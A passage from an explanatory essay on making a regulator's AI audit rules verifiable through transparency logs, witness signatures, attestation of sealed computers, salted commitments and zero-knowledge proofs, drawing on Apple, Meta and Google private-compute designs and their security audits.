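The second row is unsafe. If both sides require signatures from only three of ten witnesses, the operator can show one log to three honest witnesses and a different log to three other honest witnesses. Valsorda gives this example and says that monitors must therefore regularly receive signatures from at least eight of the ten. Any group of eight shares at least one witness with any group of three, but a split view is still possible if the only shared witness is dishonest.

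He also writes that readers are safe unless a quorum of witnesses colludes with the log. By the formula, that holds only if the monitors get signatures from all the witnesses, as in the fourth row. His keyserver accepts any two signatures from three witnesses, which are run by Google's TrustFabric team, the VPN company Mullvad and Geomys. Valsorda runs Geomys, which also operates the keyserver. Geomys could sign two versions of the log, show one to Google and the other to Mullvad, and get two signatures on each without either of them colluding. The keyserver is a demonstration, and nobody suggests that he would do this. But the inspectorate could make the same mistake with worse consequences, since a "two out of three" rule sounds reassuring.

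The inspectorate should therefore not run any witness that counts towards the minimum. It would also make sense to set different minimums for the sealed computers and the monitors. The sealed computers need only a few signatures, so a few broken witnesses don't halt audits. The monitors can wait days for the slower witnesses and should raise questions if one hasn't signed for a long time.

### Witnessing in 2026

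Public witnesses are free for log operators, but several witness operators still describe theirs as test services. The Witness Network, a shared project, keeps lists of logs that participating witnesses load automatically. Valsorda joined by adding three lines to a list. In April 2026, Transparency.dev, the site of Google's TrustFabric team, offered one witness for development and one for staging (the last stage of testing before full service), both on a best-effort basis. It was still preparing its production witness. According to Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness*, the Navigli witness has "decent odds of encountering bugs" and runs in the same process as some of Geomys' test logs.

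IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* describes a similar position in late 2026. The company, which runs certificate logs, had a testing witness and a staging witness, and had tested the staging witness with 50,000 logs. It promised to support both until December 2029. It was building a production witness but had no launch date for it.

The number of witnesses can also overstate their independence. Google's team built a small hardware witness, the ArmoredWitness, and placed fifteen with custodians around the world. A custodian can inspect the device's open-source design and follow its updates through a firmware log. Yet Transparency.dev acknowledges that one organisation, TrustFabric, is responsible for all fifteen. For the inspectorate's formula, they would be closer to one witness than to fifteen, at least if someone attacked the team that maintains them.

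An inspectorate that started today could use these services for a trial run. For audits with legal consequences, it would have to recruit its own witnesses. The best candidates would be organisations that don't depend on it for money or permission, such as universities, a foreign regulator, a newspaper or a civil liberties group. The developers could be witnesses too. They have reason to oppose a secret widening of the rules, though they may be less reliable when a change would hurt only their users.

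### Who runs the log

The three established systems divide the work differently.

| | Certificate logs | Go checksum database | Rekor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the entries | Anyone may submit a certificate that a recognised authority has issued | Google records each package version that its servers see | People who sign software through Sigstore |
| Operator of the log | Several organisations, including Google, Let's Encrypt and Geomys | Google | The Sigstore project |
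| Content of an entry | A certificate | A package's name, version and digest | An identity, a certificate and a signature |
| Check by the user's software | Signed promises, often from two or more logs | Inclusion and consistency proofs | Inclusion proof |

If the inspectorate ran its own log, it would both write the entries and maintain the list, as Google does with Go. This can work provided the witnesses and monitors are outsiders. Using an existing public log such as Rekor, where Google records its keyboard policies, would separate the two jobs. But Rekor entries identify files without containing them, so the inspectorate would still have to publish the texts elsewhere. Blauzvern and Martin-Jones (2025), in *Announcing the Sigstore Transparency Log Research Dataset*, describe a searchable copy of Rekor that Google offers to researchers, but they still advise software producers to monitor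 the log itself.

Certificate logs let anyone submit an entry, a feature worth copying. To prevent spam, the logs that Laurie and colleagues describe accept only certificates that lead back to a recognised authority. The inspectorate's log could accept any rule file with the inspectorate's signature, whoever sent it. A developer that received a signed but unlogged version could then submit it, and the inspectorate could not keep it out.

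Running a log has also become cheaper. The older software computes every proof on request. Transparency.dev's *Tile-Based Transparency Logs* describes a newer design that stores the tree as fixed files, called tiles, each containing many digests. The reader's software fetches the tiles it needs and builds the proof itself. The cryptography is unchanged, but ordinary web caches can now serve the log. Valsorda added a log to his keyserver with fewer than 500 lines of code, including the code for witnesses, and the whole log is kept in one directory. Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, has stopped running the older type of log, according to its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*.

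### When a log fails or closes

Logs can fail, as when IPng Networks had to retire one because of a bug in TesseraCT, Google's program for tiled certificate logs. Most such logs run on either TesseraCT or Sunlight, which Valsorda designed, as Vasily (2026) noted on a public forum in *Static CT Logs*. Luke Valenta replied that Chrome's team had for now rejected Cloudflare's logs, which use different software, after intermittent outages that engineers had yet to explain. Websites kept working because certificate authorities could use other logs, but an inspectorate with only one log would have no backup.

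It therefore has to decide in advance what the sealed computers do when the log is down. If they continue without it, the inspectorate can escape scrutiny by switching the log off. If they stop at once, anyone who can knock a server offline can halt every audit in the country. A compromise is possible because a sealed computer can check a saved inclusion proof without a connection. Versions of the audit code it has already checked could keep running for a fixed period, perhaps thirty days, while new versions wait for the log to return.

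The sealed computers must be able to update their list of accepted witnesses, because witnesses shut down or replace their keys (IPng Networks plans to replace its keys every year). But an inspectorate that could change the list on its own could replace witnesses critical of it with friendly ones. The list should therefore be in the log with the other rules, and a new list should take effect only after the old witnesses have countersigned its entry.

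Laurie and colleagues set out how to close a log in an orderly way. The operator announces the closure, stops accepting entries, adds any pending ones and publishes a final checkpoint. It can then destroy its signing key, and should keep the log readable until every certificate in it has expired or appears in another log. Operators can close certificate logs this way often because they divide them by expiry date. *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (Valsorda, 2026) scheduled one such log to become read-only on 13 January, go to the Internet Archive by the next day, and disappear from its own server within days.

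Audit rules have no comparable expiry date. A user whose account the inspectorate counted in 2027 may want to read that year's misuse list in 2035, perhaps for a court case. The inspectorate therefore has to keep its archive permanently, with copies outside its control. When it moves to a new log, the old log's final checkpoint should be the new log's first entry, so that the new witnesses' signatures cover the old history too.

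## Tying the running system to the logged version

The log holds the versions the inspectorate published, regardless of what the servers are running. Suppose version 2 sets a floor of 1,000 for Q3, but an official starts a slightly different program, with a floor of 1, at one developer. Every inclusion proof for version 2 would still be valid, the witnesses would keep signing checkpoints, and a monitor who read every entry would find nothing wrong.

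A correct audit program checks that its rule files are in the log before it loads them, but a malicious one could skip the check. Someone outside the sealed computer therefore has to verify which program it is running before handing over any data.

### From source text to refusal

Four things together connect the log to the running program.

1. Public source text. The inspectorate publishes the audit code as its programmers wrote it, so that others can read what it does.
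2. A reproducible build. Computers run machine instructions, which a program called a compiler produces from the source text. The output often varies with the compiler's version, the date or the names of folders, so two people who compile the same text can get files with different digests. Programmers can remove these variations, and then anyone who compiles the text gets the digest in the log.
3. Attestation. The chip signs the program's digest together with a public key that the program has just created inside the sealed environment.
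4. A data holder that refuses. The developer's software checks the chip's signature and uses an inclusion proof to check that the digest is in the log. If both checks succeed, it encrypts the records with the public key from the attestation, so that only this program can read them. Otherwise it sends nothing.

| What is missing | What could happen at a developer |
|---|---|
| Public source text | Outsiders have only machine instructions to study, and overlook the part that splits the Q3 count by city |
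| Reproducible build | The published text has a floor of 1,000, but somebody compiled the logged program from a copy with a floor of 1 |
| Attestation | The logged program is harmless, but the server runs another one |
| Inclusion proof | The developer compares the program with a digest that the inspectorate sent by email, and outsiders never learn that this version exists |
| Refusal | The attestation shows an unlogged program, and the records go to it anyway |

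Without a reproducible build, the digest in the attestation would match the digest in the log even if the program was not built from the source code that readers study. This gap is the hardest to notice because every automatic check would still succeed.

Even the complete chain covers only the program, so a developer could feed false records to the right audit code and the attestation would look the same.

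### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple applies most of this chain to Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that need a larger model than an iPhone, iPad or Mac can run. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the post that introduced the design in 2024, says that the user's device encrypts each request for a small group of servers and gives the key only to those whose attested digests match a release in a public transparency log. The servers load only code that Apple has signed, and the attestation covers all of it. They have no remote login, so an engineer can't add a program later, even during an outage.

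Apple logs each production release before publishing the software. It promises to publish within 90 days of logging, or when the relevant software updates become available, whichever is sooner. A release may therefore process people's requests for up to three months while researchers have only its digest. An inspectorate that changes its rules a few times a year could publish each program before first running it.

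Outsiders can inspect far more of the system than they can rebuild. Apple publishes every production release as a binary (a file of machine instructions), but only "a subset of the security-critical PCC source code". Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* names four projects whose source people may read under a limited-use licence:

- the code that creates and checks attestations,
- the software on the user's device that enforces the log check,
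- the filter for the servers' operating records,
- the research tools.

According to a copy of Apple's security guide that ConductAtlas stored in August 2026, source was still available only for "certain security-critical PCC components".

Apple publishes so little of the source code that nobody outside the company can compile a complete release and compare its digest with the log. Researchers can download the binary, confirm that its digest matches the logged one, and run it on a Mac in a simulated server. Apple had to adapt the boot process and the operating system kernel for the simulation. These checks are good evidence that Apple hasn't swapped the software, but weaker evidence that the software has no well-hidden flaw, because machine code is much harder to read than source code. Apple pays people who find flaws, including up to $100,000 for making a server run code that its attestation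 doesn't cover.

On 8 June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, where it uses Nvidia's graphics processors, Intel's sealed environments and a Google security chip. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple's own servers continue to run in parallel. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two additions for hardware that Apple doesn't control. An append-only ledger lists every Google Cloud machine in the system, to guard against supply-chain tampering. Attestation of any component that could leak user data must rely on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so a weakness in one vendor's chips should not be enough to fake it.

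The June announcement promised binaries and research tools for the Google version but did not mention source code. It said the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer and left the technical details for an updated security guide later in the year. By November, Observer's *Apple Software Chief Craig Federighi Opens Siri AI to App Developers* (2026) reported that Apple's most capable cloud model runs on Nvidia processors in Google Cloud.

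Apple alone controls which software its devices trust, whether that software runs in its own buildings or Google's. It writes and approves the server software, and it writes the software on the phone that decides whether to send the data. Researchers can use the log to catch Apple approving a bad release, but they can't prevent the approval. The inspectorate's position differs in that the developers who hold the data can write their own checking software.

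### What auditors found in WhatsApp's system

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, can't read them. Meta's Private Processing lets users send messages to a language model in a sealed environment for AI features such as summaries of long chats. According to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), the app checks the attested digests against a third party's ledger before it connects. NCC Group, one of two security companies that Meta hired, identifies the third party in its *Public Report* (2025) as Cloudflare, whose logs also include digests of the model's prompts.

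Six consultants from the other company, Trail of Bits, spent twelve engineer-weeks on the system in February 2025. They assumed that the attackers were Meta employees with physical access to the servers. In *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) found no sign that Meta could see user data during processing or kept it afterwards. They also reported 28 issues and later checked Meta's fixes.

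| Outcome after Meta's fixes | High severity | Medium severity | Low severity | Informational | All issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| Partly fixed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Not fixed | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 8 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 |

In April 2026, Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (a TEE, or trusted execution environment, is another name for a sealed environment) described the issues as gaps in implementation, not flaws in the idea. Trail of Bits expected other builders to repeat them.

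Two of the high-severity issues concerned inputs loaded after measurement. The chip measures the software by taking a digest of it as the sealed environment starts. WhatsApp's environment then read some settings, and some tables describing the hardware, that the digest didn't cover. Someone in control of the surrounding machine could have altered them to change how the program behaved, and the attestation would still have been valid. Meta now accepts only a fixed set of settings and checks their values, and it has added a digest of the expected hardware tables to the measurement.

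The inspectorate could easily make the same mistake. If its program read the floor of 1,000 from a settings file after the measurement, an official could change it to 1 without changing the attested digest or the log. To prevent this, the program can include the floor in its own measured code, or it can compute the file's digest and refuse to start unless an inclusion proof matches. WhatsApp's system checked some files this way, but Hess and colleagues found that the main service might start even after a failed check. Meta corrected this, and in tests a failed check now prevents start-up.

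Another high-severity issue was the lack of a *freshness check*, because the attestations contained nothing tied to the current connection. Anyone who had once broken into a sealed environment and taken its keys could have kept presenting its old attestation as proof of a sound system. Meta's app now supplies a new random number for each connection and rejects any attestation that doesn't contain it. The developers' software should do the same. Otherwise, the inspectorate's sealed computer could pass a check in June with an attestation from March.

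The app had also accepted proofs of logging regardless of their age, so Meta could have gone back to an old version with a known weakness. Entries for the sealed environment's software now expire after three weeks. Hess and colleagues had suggested considering 24 hours and would still prefer a shorter period. If the inspectorate's entries expired too, someone would have to regularly re-enter every current version.

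The app also hadn't checked which of Meta's logs a proof came from, so it would have accepted one from a test log that nobody monitored. Meta now limits the app to a list of trusted logs. A developer's software therefore needs the identity of the inspectorate's log and the list of accepted witnesses built in.

Meta has only partly solved the problem of reproducibility. When Hess and colleagues first examined the system, one Meta engineer could have added malicious code, possibly by changing a single instruction in one file, and even the company's security staff were highly unlikely to discover it. The researchers judged the system by a standard they call "eventual transparency", which allows malicious code to run for a while as long as somebody will probably find it. A log can meet that standard only if outsiders can understand the logged software well enough to find the code. Meta has since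 automated its builds, recorded the digests of open-source components, and based the part that runs the language model on a public project. These steps help Meta's staff more than outsiders, who still can't reproduce the complete software from source.

Hess and colleagues also recommend requiring two people from separate teams to publish a digest, one who is responsible for the change and one who confirms that the digest came from the automatic build. An inspectorate could require the second signature to come from outside the organisation.

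One unresolved issue is that the app relies on a single outside party to be honest about the log. Meta replied that an attack would need two organisations to collude and that a future version would let the app verify the entries cryptographically. Hess and colleagues rated the issue informational, the lowest severity. It could matter more in an audit by a regulator, since a state can pressure a domestic log operator in ways that a company usually can't.

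### Matching binaries to the log at Google

Google's Private AI Compute, a similar service, runs Gemini models for features on phones. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says that Google publishes digests of the server programs in a ledger before the programs handle any traffic. As of November 2025, Google had not yet let outside experts inspect the attestations and the programs, but planned to in later releases.

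NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's system between April and September 2025. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) examined, among other things, how an auditor would match a running program to its log entry. They found that only Google and auditors with access to its internal systems could tell whether a component had been compromised. Google told them the procedure was still under development.

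They also found gaps in the procedure that an auditor might not notice:

- The instructions for auditors didn't explain how to tell whether a signing key was legitimate, so a signature from an attacker's key would have passed.
- In the example data, the automatic check for inclusion in Rekor was switched off. Auditors presumably had to check inclusion by hand.
- Some programs might read configuration files with security settings that the log didn't cover. Anderson and colleagues couldn't tell and recommended logging them.

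The unlogged configuration files would repeat the WhatsApp problem. The other two gaps are harder to see from outside, because an auditor who followed the instructions would get a reassuring result that established little. An inspectorate that publishes a checking tool should also publish an example that the tool must reject, such as a program with a forged signature.

Private AI Compute also differs from Apple's and Meta's systems in who refuses an unverified server. According to Anderson and colleagues, the phone relies on a fixed public key, and a Google service holds the matching private key. That service decrypts data only for a server with a permit from Google's central scheduling system, which checks the server's attestation before issuing one. A dishonest employee would have to get past several separate groups, but Google still decides which servers can have the data decrypted.

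| | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | WhatsApp's Private Processing | Google's Private AI Compute, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can inspect | All binaries, and source for selected parts | Log entries and source for some parts, with the release of binaries planned | Digests only, unless Google admits them as auditors |
| Can they rebuild the complete software? | No | No | No |
| Who checks the attestation before sending data? | The user's device | The user's app | Google's internal services |

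### Attacks on the chip itself

The chain also assumes that the chip's signing key stays secret. Researchers have published physical attacks, which generally require access to the machine, on the sealed environments of both AMD and Intel. Trail of Bits points out that AMD doesn't claim to protect fully against advanced attacks of this kind. Somebody who obtained a chip's key could sign an attestation for a program the chip never ran, and no entry in the log would look wrong.

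Companies try to limit the damage in other ways. Apple photographs the parts of each of its own servers at high resolution, seals the case with a tamper switch, and has an outside observer monitor the checks when the server reaches the data centre. It also hides which user sent a request, so an attacker who has compromised one server can't steer a particular person's data to it. Meta now publishes a digest of each chip's certificate in a Cloudflare log. Hess and colleagues count this as a partial fix because outsiders can't tell from the log whether someone has tampered with a chip.

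The inspectorate can't hide a user among millions of others, because it has only twelve developers and everyone knows whose records are on which machine. The machine is also in the developer's building, and the developer may want to read the inspectorate's secret test questions or change an answer. Putting the machines in a neutral data centre, in tamper-evident cases, would help. So would adding a list of approved chips as an eleventh item in the inventory of things to log, because an official who could quietly add a chip with a stolen key could compromise the system without changing the audit code.

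### Who refuses in an AI audit

In Apple's and Meta's systems, the device or app that checks the attestation belongs to the person whose data is at stake, while in the inspectorate's audit the developer checks it. The developer's software can reject any program that has no log entry, and the developer has good reason to do so when the question concerns its secrets. It would probably notice at once if an unlogged version of Q1 asked for the exact size of its largest training run.

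The people in the records have no such check. A user whose account the developer flagged under the misuse list has no device taking part in the audit and may not know about the flag. If an unlogged version of Q3 broke down flagged accounts by city, the users would bear the harm, and the developer might not object because it wants to avoid a dispute with its regulator. The Gboard method doesn't help here because it relies on each phone encrypting the words its owner typed, whereas the developer creates the flags on its own servers.

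A law could free developers from any obligation to answer an unlogged query and penalise those who answered one. If the developer also encrypted the flagged accounts and split the key with, say, a data protection authority, the sealed computer could read them only after both had checked the attestation. This would be a stronger safeguard because it would protect users even if the developer were willing to answer an unlogged query, but it would let another body delay audits.

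Developers could also publish the attestation from each run, so outsiders could check that every published run used a logged version. Outsiders would still have to trust that the developer had published every run.

### The second channel

Even with a valid attestation and inclusion proof, another program may have read the same data. To rule that out, outsiders would need a complete account of where the data is stored and who can access it, which no log of audit rules contains.

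Google's documentation says that only three programs in its system handle users' raw data. Anderson and colleagues could check how those three were set up, but found it infeasible to confirm that no user data reached any other program. They also reviewed more than 370 connections to other services, most of them only lightly. Google acknowledged that a malicious program could ignore the rules on which connections it may use. Anderson and colleagues conclude that Google has strongly limited what a rogue employee could do, but that the company as a whole could still decide to extract the data.

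They consider this unavoidable for now, because a processor has to see the data it works on and its maker could always build in a way to copy that data. Cryptographers can compute on encrypted data, or divide the work among several companies so that none sees everything. But these methods can so far handle only simple tasks, and running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation than those tasks do.

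The inspectorate has easier ways to bypass its log. The developer needs its training records and flagged accounts every day, so it keeps readable copies outside the sealed environment. An official could request the list of accounts by letter, the police could demand it with a warrant, or a second sealed computer running a different program could read the same database. Google's keyboard system ties each encrypted upload to its logged policy, but the typed words remain on the phone, where other software may have access to them.

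The sealed computer can encrypt the Q3 count so that only the inspectorate can read it, as version 1 of the rules requires. But once an official has decrypted the count, nothing in the hardware or the log prevents him from forwarding it to the police.

A law could forbid the inspectorate from acting on any answer that didn't come from a logged version. A fine based on a leaked list would then fail in court, which would remove much of the incentive to obtain the list. The law would not deter an official who only wanted to know who was on it.

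## Rules that cannot be published in full

So far the inspectorate has published every rule as readable text, but publishing some rules would defeat their purpose or put people at risk. Officials who don't want to explain themselves can make the same claim, so the inspectorate needs a way to hide what it must and still let outsiders check something about the hidden rules.

### Good reasons for secrecy

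Test questions are the strongest case for withholding part of a rule, since a developer could train a model on published ones. Even an honest developer could do this by accident, because companies train models on internet text, which could include a public log. Nobody can delete a log entry, so the inspectorate would have to write new questions after every audit.

The Gemini trial in August was an attempt to solve this problem. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, two organisations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in sealed environments on Google's cloud. AVERI, an institute that works on independent AI audits, used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that builds benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own prompts. Neither organisation could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind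 could not see the prompts or the model's responses. OpenMined, which makes PySyft, says that in every earlier evaluation one side had to take a risk, because either the company handed over its model or the evaluator showed the company its test, perhaps just by sending the prompts through the company's ordinary interface.

MLCommons could not publish its prompts without spoiling them, but it could safely have logged a digest of them. If two companies' models were tested at different times on prompts with the same digest, outsiders would know that both scores came from the same questions.

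Rules for detecting misconduct are easier to evade once people can read them. If, for example, the misuse list flags any account that asks about a certain toxin more than five times in a week, a careful user who knows this will stop at five. *Secret Law* (2018), a law article on rules that governments hide, lists preventing circumvention as one reason for secrecy. Sometimes even the existence of a rule is sensitive. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) studies the sealed court orders that let US investigators obtain people's data from technology companies. It notes that in an area with little crime, a criminal organisation might change its behaviour if it learned only that a particular judge had approved some surveillance.

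Publishing other lists would itself cause harm. An entry precise enough to catch somebody trying to make a virus more contagious may also reveal which technique to ask about. Publishing a list of suspects would reveal their names. Services that search for images of child abuse compare uploads with a list of fingerprints of known images, and an offender who had the list could alter an image until it no longer matched.

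These reasons apply to only part of the inspectorate's inventory. The inspectorate can publish who receives the answers, how often a question may run and which versions it has withdrawn, because none of this helps anybody evade an audit. It can also publish the floor of 1,000 in Q3, which only protects users. Publishing the threshold in Q1 could tempt a developer to stop training just below 10^26 operations, but developers have to know at what scale their legal duties begin. The audit code can also be public if it reads the sensitive parts from separate files. That leaves the misuse list, the prompts and thresholds that determine which accounts match it, and perhaps the filter that selects records.

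*Secret Law* also lists protecting government deliberations as a reason for secrecy. This could justify hiding drafts of a rule, but hardly a rule already in force.

### Entries that contain only a digest

For each hidden file, the inspectorate can make a *digest-only entry*, which publishes the file's type, date and digest but not its text. WhatsApp's Private Processing already has such entries for some files. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), a white paper last updated on 20 October 2026, divides the logged files into five types and lists twelve series of entries.

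| Logged files | Who may read them |
|---|---|
| Programs | Eligible researchers |
| Revocation lists | Eligible researchers |
| Identities of authorised host machines | Eligible researchers |
| Models | Meta only |
| System prompts | Meta only |
| Thresholds for integrity checks, integrity database, list of trending topics | Unclear: they have their own series, but the five types don't mention them |

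"Integrity" is Meta's usual word for enforcing its content rules. Meta says the private files include no code. But the private prompts, and the possibly private thresholds and database, closely match the inspectorate's prompts, thresholds and misuse list. Changing Meta's prompts, thresholds or database could change what the system does without changing its code.

Separate series make digest-only entries more informative. If only the digest for the integrity thresholds changes, a reader learns which day Meta edited the thresholds file and can compare that date with the news. She can't tell whether Meta made the checks stricter or looser, or only corrected a comment in the file.

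People can also compare digests to check whether they got the same rules. WhatsApp users can switch on a report, off by default, that records digests of the shared files that the sealed environment loaded. Two users who compare reports can see whether Meta gave them different lists of trending topics. The inspectorate's twelve developers could do the same with the misuse list, and if one had a different digest, they would know the inspectorate had singled out that developer.

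A private prompt can also work as a disclosure rule. When a WhatsApp user asks for recent news, a model in the sealed environment writes a search query from the request and the relevant parts of the conversation. The query goes in plain text to Meta's ordinary servers, which send it to a search company. Meta says it designed the model and its prompts so that only the minimum necessary data leaves the sealed environment. If Meta loosened those prompts, outsiders would see only a new digest.

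Two other safeguards limit the damage. Each query is limited to 100 characters and each request to five queries, so at most 500 characters can leave this way per request. Users can also read every query in the app and might notice if the queries became too revealing, whereas the people in the inspectorate's records cannot see the answers about them.

Meta says in a footnote that its log is a simple one maintained by Cloudflare, not a Merkle tree. Cloudflare timestamps, sequentially numbers and signs each entry. The app checks this signature but gets neither the inclusion proof nor the consistency proof described earlier. Researchers can fetch the latest entries from Cloudflare, and anyone who saved them all could later show that an old one had changed. Everyone else has to trust Cloudflare to keep old entries unchanged. This is a weakness particularly for digest-only entries, because they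 give outsiders little besides a history of changes.

### Guessing a short rule from its digest

Outsiders can guess a hidden file's contents and check each guess against the file's digest, even though nobody can calculate the contents from the digest. Suppose a hidden file contains only the line "match after 250 messages", and everyone knows the format because the audit code is public. If the number is between 1 and 1,000, an outsider can compute the digests of all 1,000 possible files and see which one is in the log. A laptop can do this in a fraction of a second.

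Longer files can be just as easy to guess. If an outsider knows that a file names two recipients, in alphabetical order, from a register of 500 public bodies, they have only 124,750 possible versions to try. Somebody who already has the first 200 entries of the misuse list could try thousands of phrases for entry 201.

The remedy is a *salt*, a long random string that the inspectorate adds to the text before computing the digest:

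logged digest = HASH(text || salt).

Frankle and colleagues do this with SHA-256 and a salt of 256 random bits. An outsider would have to try each of the 1,000 numbers with each of the 2^256 possible salts, which no computer could do. Cryptographers call the resulting digest a *commitment*. It hides the text and binds the inspectorate, which can't later find a different text and salt with the same digest. To prove what the rule was, the inspectorate opens the commitment by publishing the original text and salt, so that anybody can recompute the digest.

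The sealed computers also need the salt, because they must check that the hidden file matches its log entry before loading it. The inspectorate can send them the file and the salt encrypted, so the inclusion check described earlier still works. In a similar scheme by Frankle and colleagues, the judge puts the salt in the secret court order, because publishing it would again let others guess what the order says.

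A salt has to be random, secret and new for every change of text. When the inspectorate logs an unchanged file again because its entry has expired, it should reuse the old salt, because a new one would change the digest and make a routine renewal look like a new rule. The inspectorate also has to keep its salts safe for years, because without them it can't prove which text it logged.

Salting makes leaks harder to verify. If an employee gave a newspaper a hidden rule and the log contained its unsalted digest, the newspaper could confirm within seconds that the text was genuine. With a salted digest, the employee would have to leak the salt as well. The release process that Meta describes has no salting step. Salting would be pointless for a model file of many gigabytes, which nobody could guess, but someone might be able to guess the contents of a short threshold file. Anyone who got WhatsApp's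 AI to repeat its full prompt could also check the text against the log.

Log entries are permanent, so a commitment may also have to keep its contents hidden through decades of progress in computing. For very sensitive matters, Frankle and colleagues mention the Pedersen commitment, which hides its contents even from an attacker with unlimited computing power. They think this guarantee could persuade cautious institutions, such as courts, to accept a public record.

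A salted entry reveals even less about a rule than a bare digest does. The inspectorate can partly make up for this by publishing the rule's text later, showing it to selected reviewers, proving a property of the rule, or publishing totals.

### Publishing the text later

Many secrets need to be kept only for a while. Once MLCommons stops using a set of prompts, for example, publishing them does no harm, and anyone could then check them against the digest it had logged.

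The danger is that nobody ever publishes the withheld rules. Frankle and colleagues draw on Stephen Smith, a US federal magistrate judge who found that courts forget many of their sealed orders, so that temporary seals become permanent. To get such an order, a member of the public would have to learn that it existed, confirm that the seal had expired, and ask the right courthouse. In Frankle and colleagues' design, the judge posts a commitment to each order and the date its seal ends in a public ledger. After that date anyone can ask for the text. The judge either sends it with the salt used in the commitment or refuses, and the public can see which orders are overdue.

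The inspectorate can go further because its audits depend on machines that check the log. The sealed computers could refuse a new misuse list until the log contained the readable text and salt of the list from two years before, so the inspectorate could not update its rules if it forgot to publish.

Delayed publication works badly for rules that do harm quickly. If the list gained an entry on advice about organising a strike, trade unions would find out two years after the inspectorate had counted the accounts. Fear of later embarrassment might still deter some officials, though probably not those who expect to leave before publication.

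### Showing the rule to selected reviewers

Reviewers can read a hidden rule before or while it applies. The inspectorate could invite a judge, an academic and a civil liberties lawyer to read the misuse list under a duty of secrecy. They can compute the list's salted digest themselves and check it against the log to confirm that they were given the logged list, not a milder version prepared for them.

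Meta promises to let eligible researchers inspect its programs, revocation lists and host identities, and run the programs in conditions close to those of the real service. Security fixes may delay a release, typically by up to 90 days. Even these researchers will not see the models or the system prompts, so they might find no fault in the code and still not know what instructions it gives the model. The search feature shows that a prompt can affect privacy.

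Outsiders have to trust whoever chose the reviewers, and the reviewers need enough information. Frankle and colleagues report that the US court overseeing national-security surveillance has complained that it can't independently check whether agencies obey its orders. The court meets in secret, so the public knows even less.

*Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) considers systems that compare users' encrypted images with a secret list of known images of child abuse. Critics fear that a government could add other images to the list. The paper proposes that outside groups, such as child-protection organisations, certify the list, so that users can verify the approval without seeing the list. It would be hard to get several groups in different countries to certify a list that included a picture of a protest, though this safeguard depends on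 how well the groups check the list.

### Proving something about a hidden rule

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a reader that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose the inspectorate wants to hide how many messages it takes to flag an account but assure users that the number is at least five. It logs a commitment c to the number t, with salt s, and proves that

there are values t and s for which c = HASH(t || s) and t ≥ 5.

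Software turns this statement into a long series of additions and multiplications. The inspectorate runs them with the real t and s, and the software condenses the result into a short string, using random numbers to mask the secret values. Anyone can check the string against c. If t were 3, the inspectorate could not feasibly produce a string that passed. A valid string reveals nothing about t except that it is at least 5.

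Several groups have proposed proofs of this kind for secret rules. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) covers automated decisions about people, such as selecting them for tax audits or granting them visas. The agency commits to its decision rule before using it. With each decision, it supplies a proof that the committed rule, applied to this person's data, gave this result. The agency therefore can't quietly use a harsher rule for one applicant. People still have to trust that the rule is fair and that the data about them is right.

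*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) applies the idea to laws that the government itself classifies. Officials publish commitments to their records and prove that the records follow the law, without revealing either. The design prevents back-dating and makes deletions accountable. In one variant, an organisation that broke a rule would pay a fee without revealing what it had done. The system could run on Ethereum, a public blockchain that can run programs. The paper opens with a parable by Kafka in which people are sure that the nobles apply the secret laws scrupulously, but still find it painful to be "ruled by laws that one does not know". Proofs of compliance would not resolve that complaint, because the laws would remain secret.

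Frankle and colleagues built and timed a similar system for surveillance orders. The judge commits to an order, then the investigators commit to their request to the company and prove that it concerns the same account as the order. The company does the same for the data it hands over. In 2016, a Brooklyn prosecutor was arrested for using forged judges' signatures to spy on a love interest for about a year. Under this scheme, the prosecutor's request would have had no matching commitment from a judge.

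They implemented three kinds of proof and tested them on hidden texts of 16 to 1,232 bytes, on a computer with 16 processor cores.

| Statement proved | Size of the proof | Size of the key for checking it | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author knows the text behind a commitment | 287 bytes | 10.6 KB | A few milliseconds |
| Two commitments contain the same text | 287 bytes | 20.8 KB | A few milliseconds |
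| A commitment contains the same text as one of 1,000 others | 287 bytes | 10.2 MB | Up to 338 milliseconds |

Making a proof took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and the proving key could take up hundreds of megabytes. The version with 1,000 candidates exists because the simpler match reveals which judge approved a request and when.

This much computation would not be a problem for the inspectorate. A misuse list with 200 entries of 100 characters is 20,000 bytes long, about sixteen times the longest text in the tests. If proving time kept growing in proportion to length, a proof about the list might take half an hour on a similar machine, and the inspectorate would need perhaps five such proofs a year.

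Even the first kind of proof in the table would improve a digest-only entry, by showing that the inspectorate has a text and salt and could open the entry. Without it, an official could log a random string as the "digest" of a rule that didn't exist, and nobody would notice until the publication date.

Proofs of this type depend on a setup step that uses secret random numbers. Anybody who kept the numbers could forge proofs of false statements. Frankle and colleagues suggest that several institutions carry out the step together, so that the keys are sound if at least one institution is honest and destroys its share. The inspectorate could ask the developers and a few universities to take part. Some newer kinds of proof don't need a secret setup, but they are longer.

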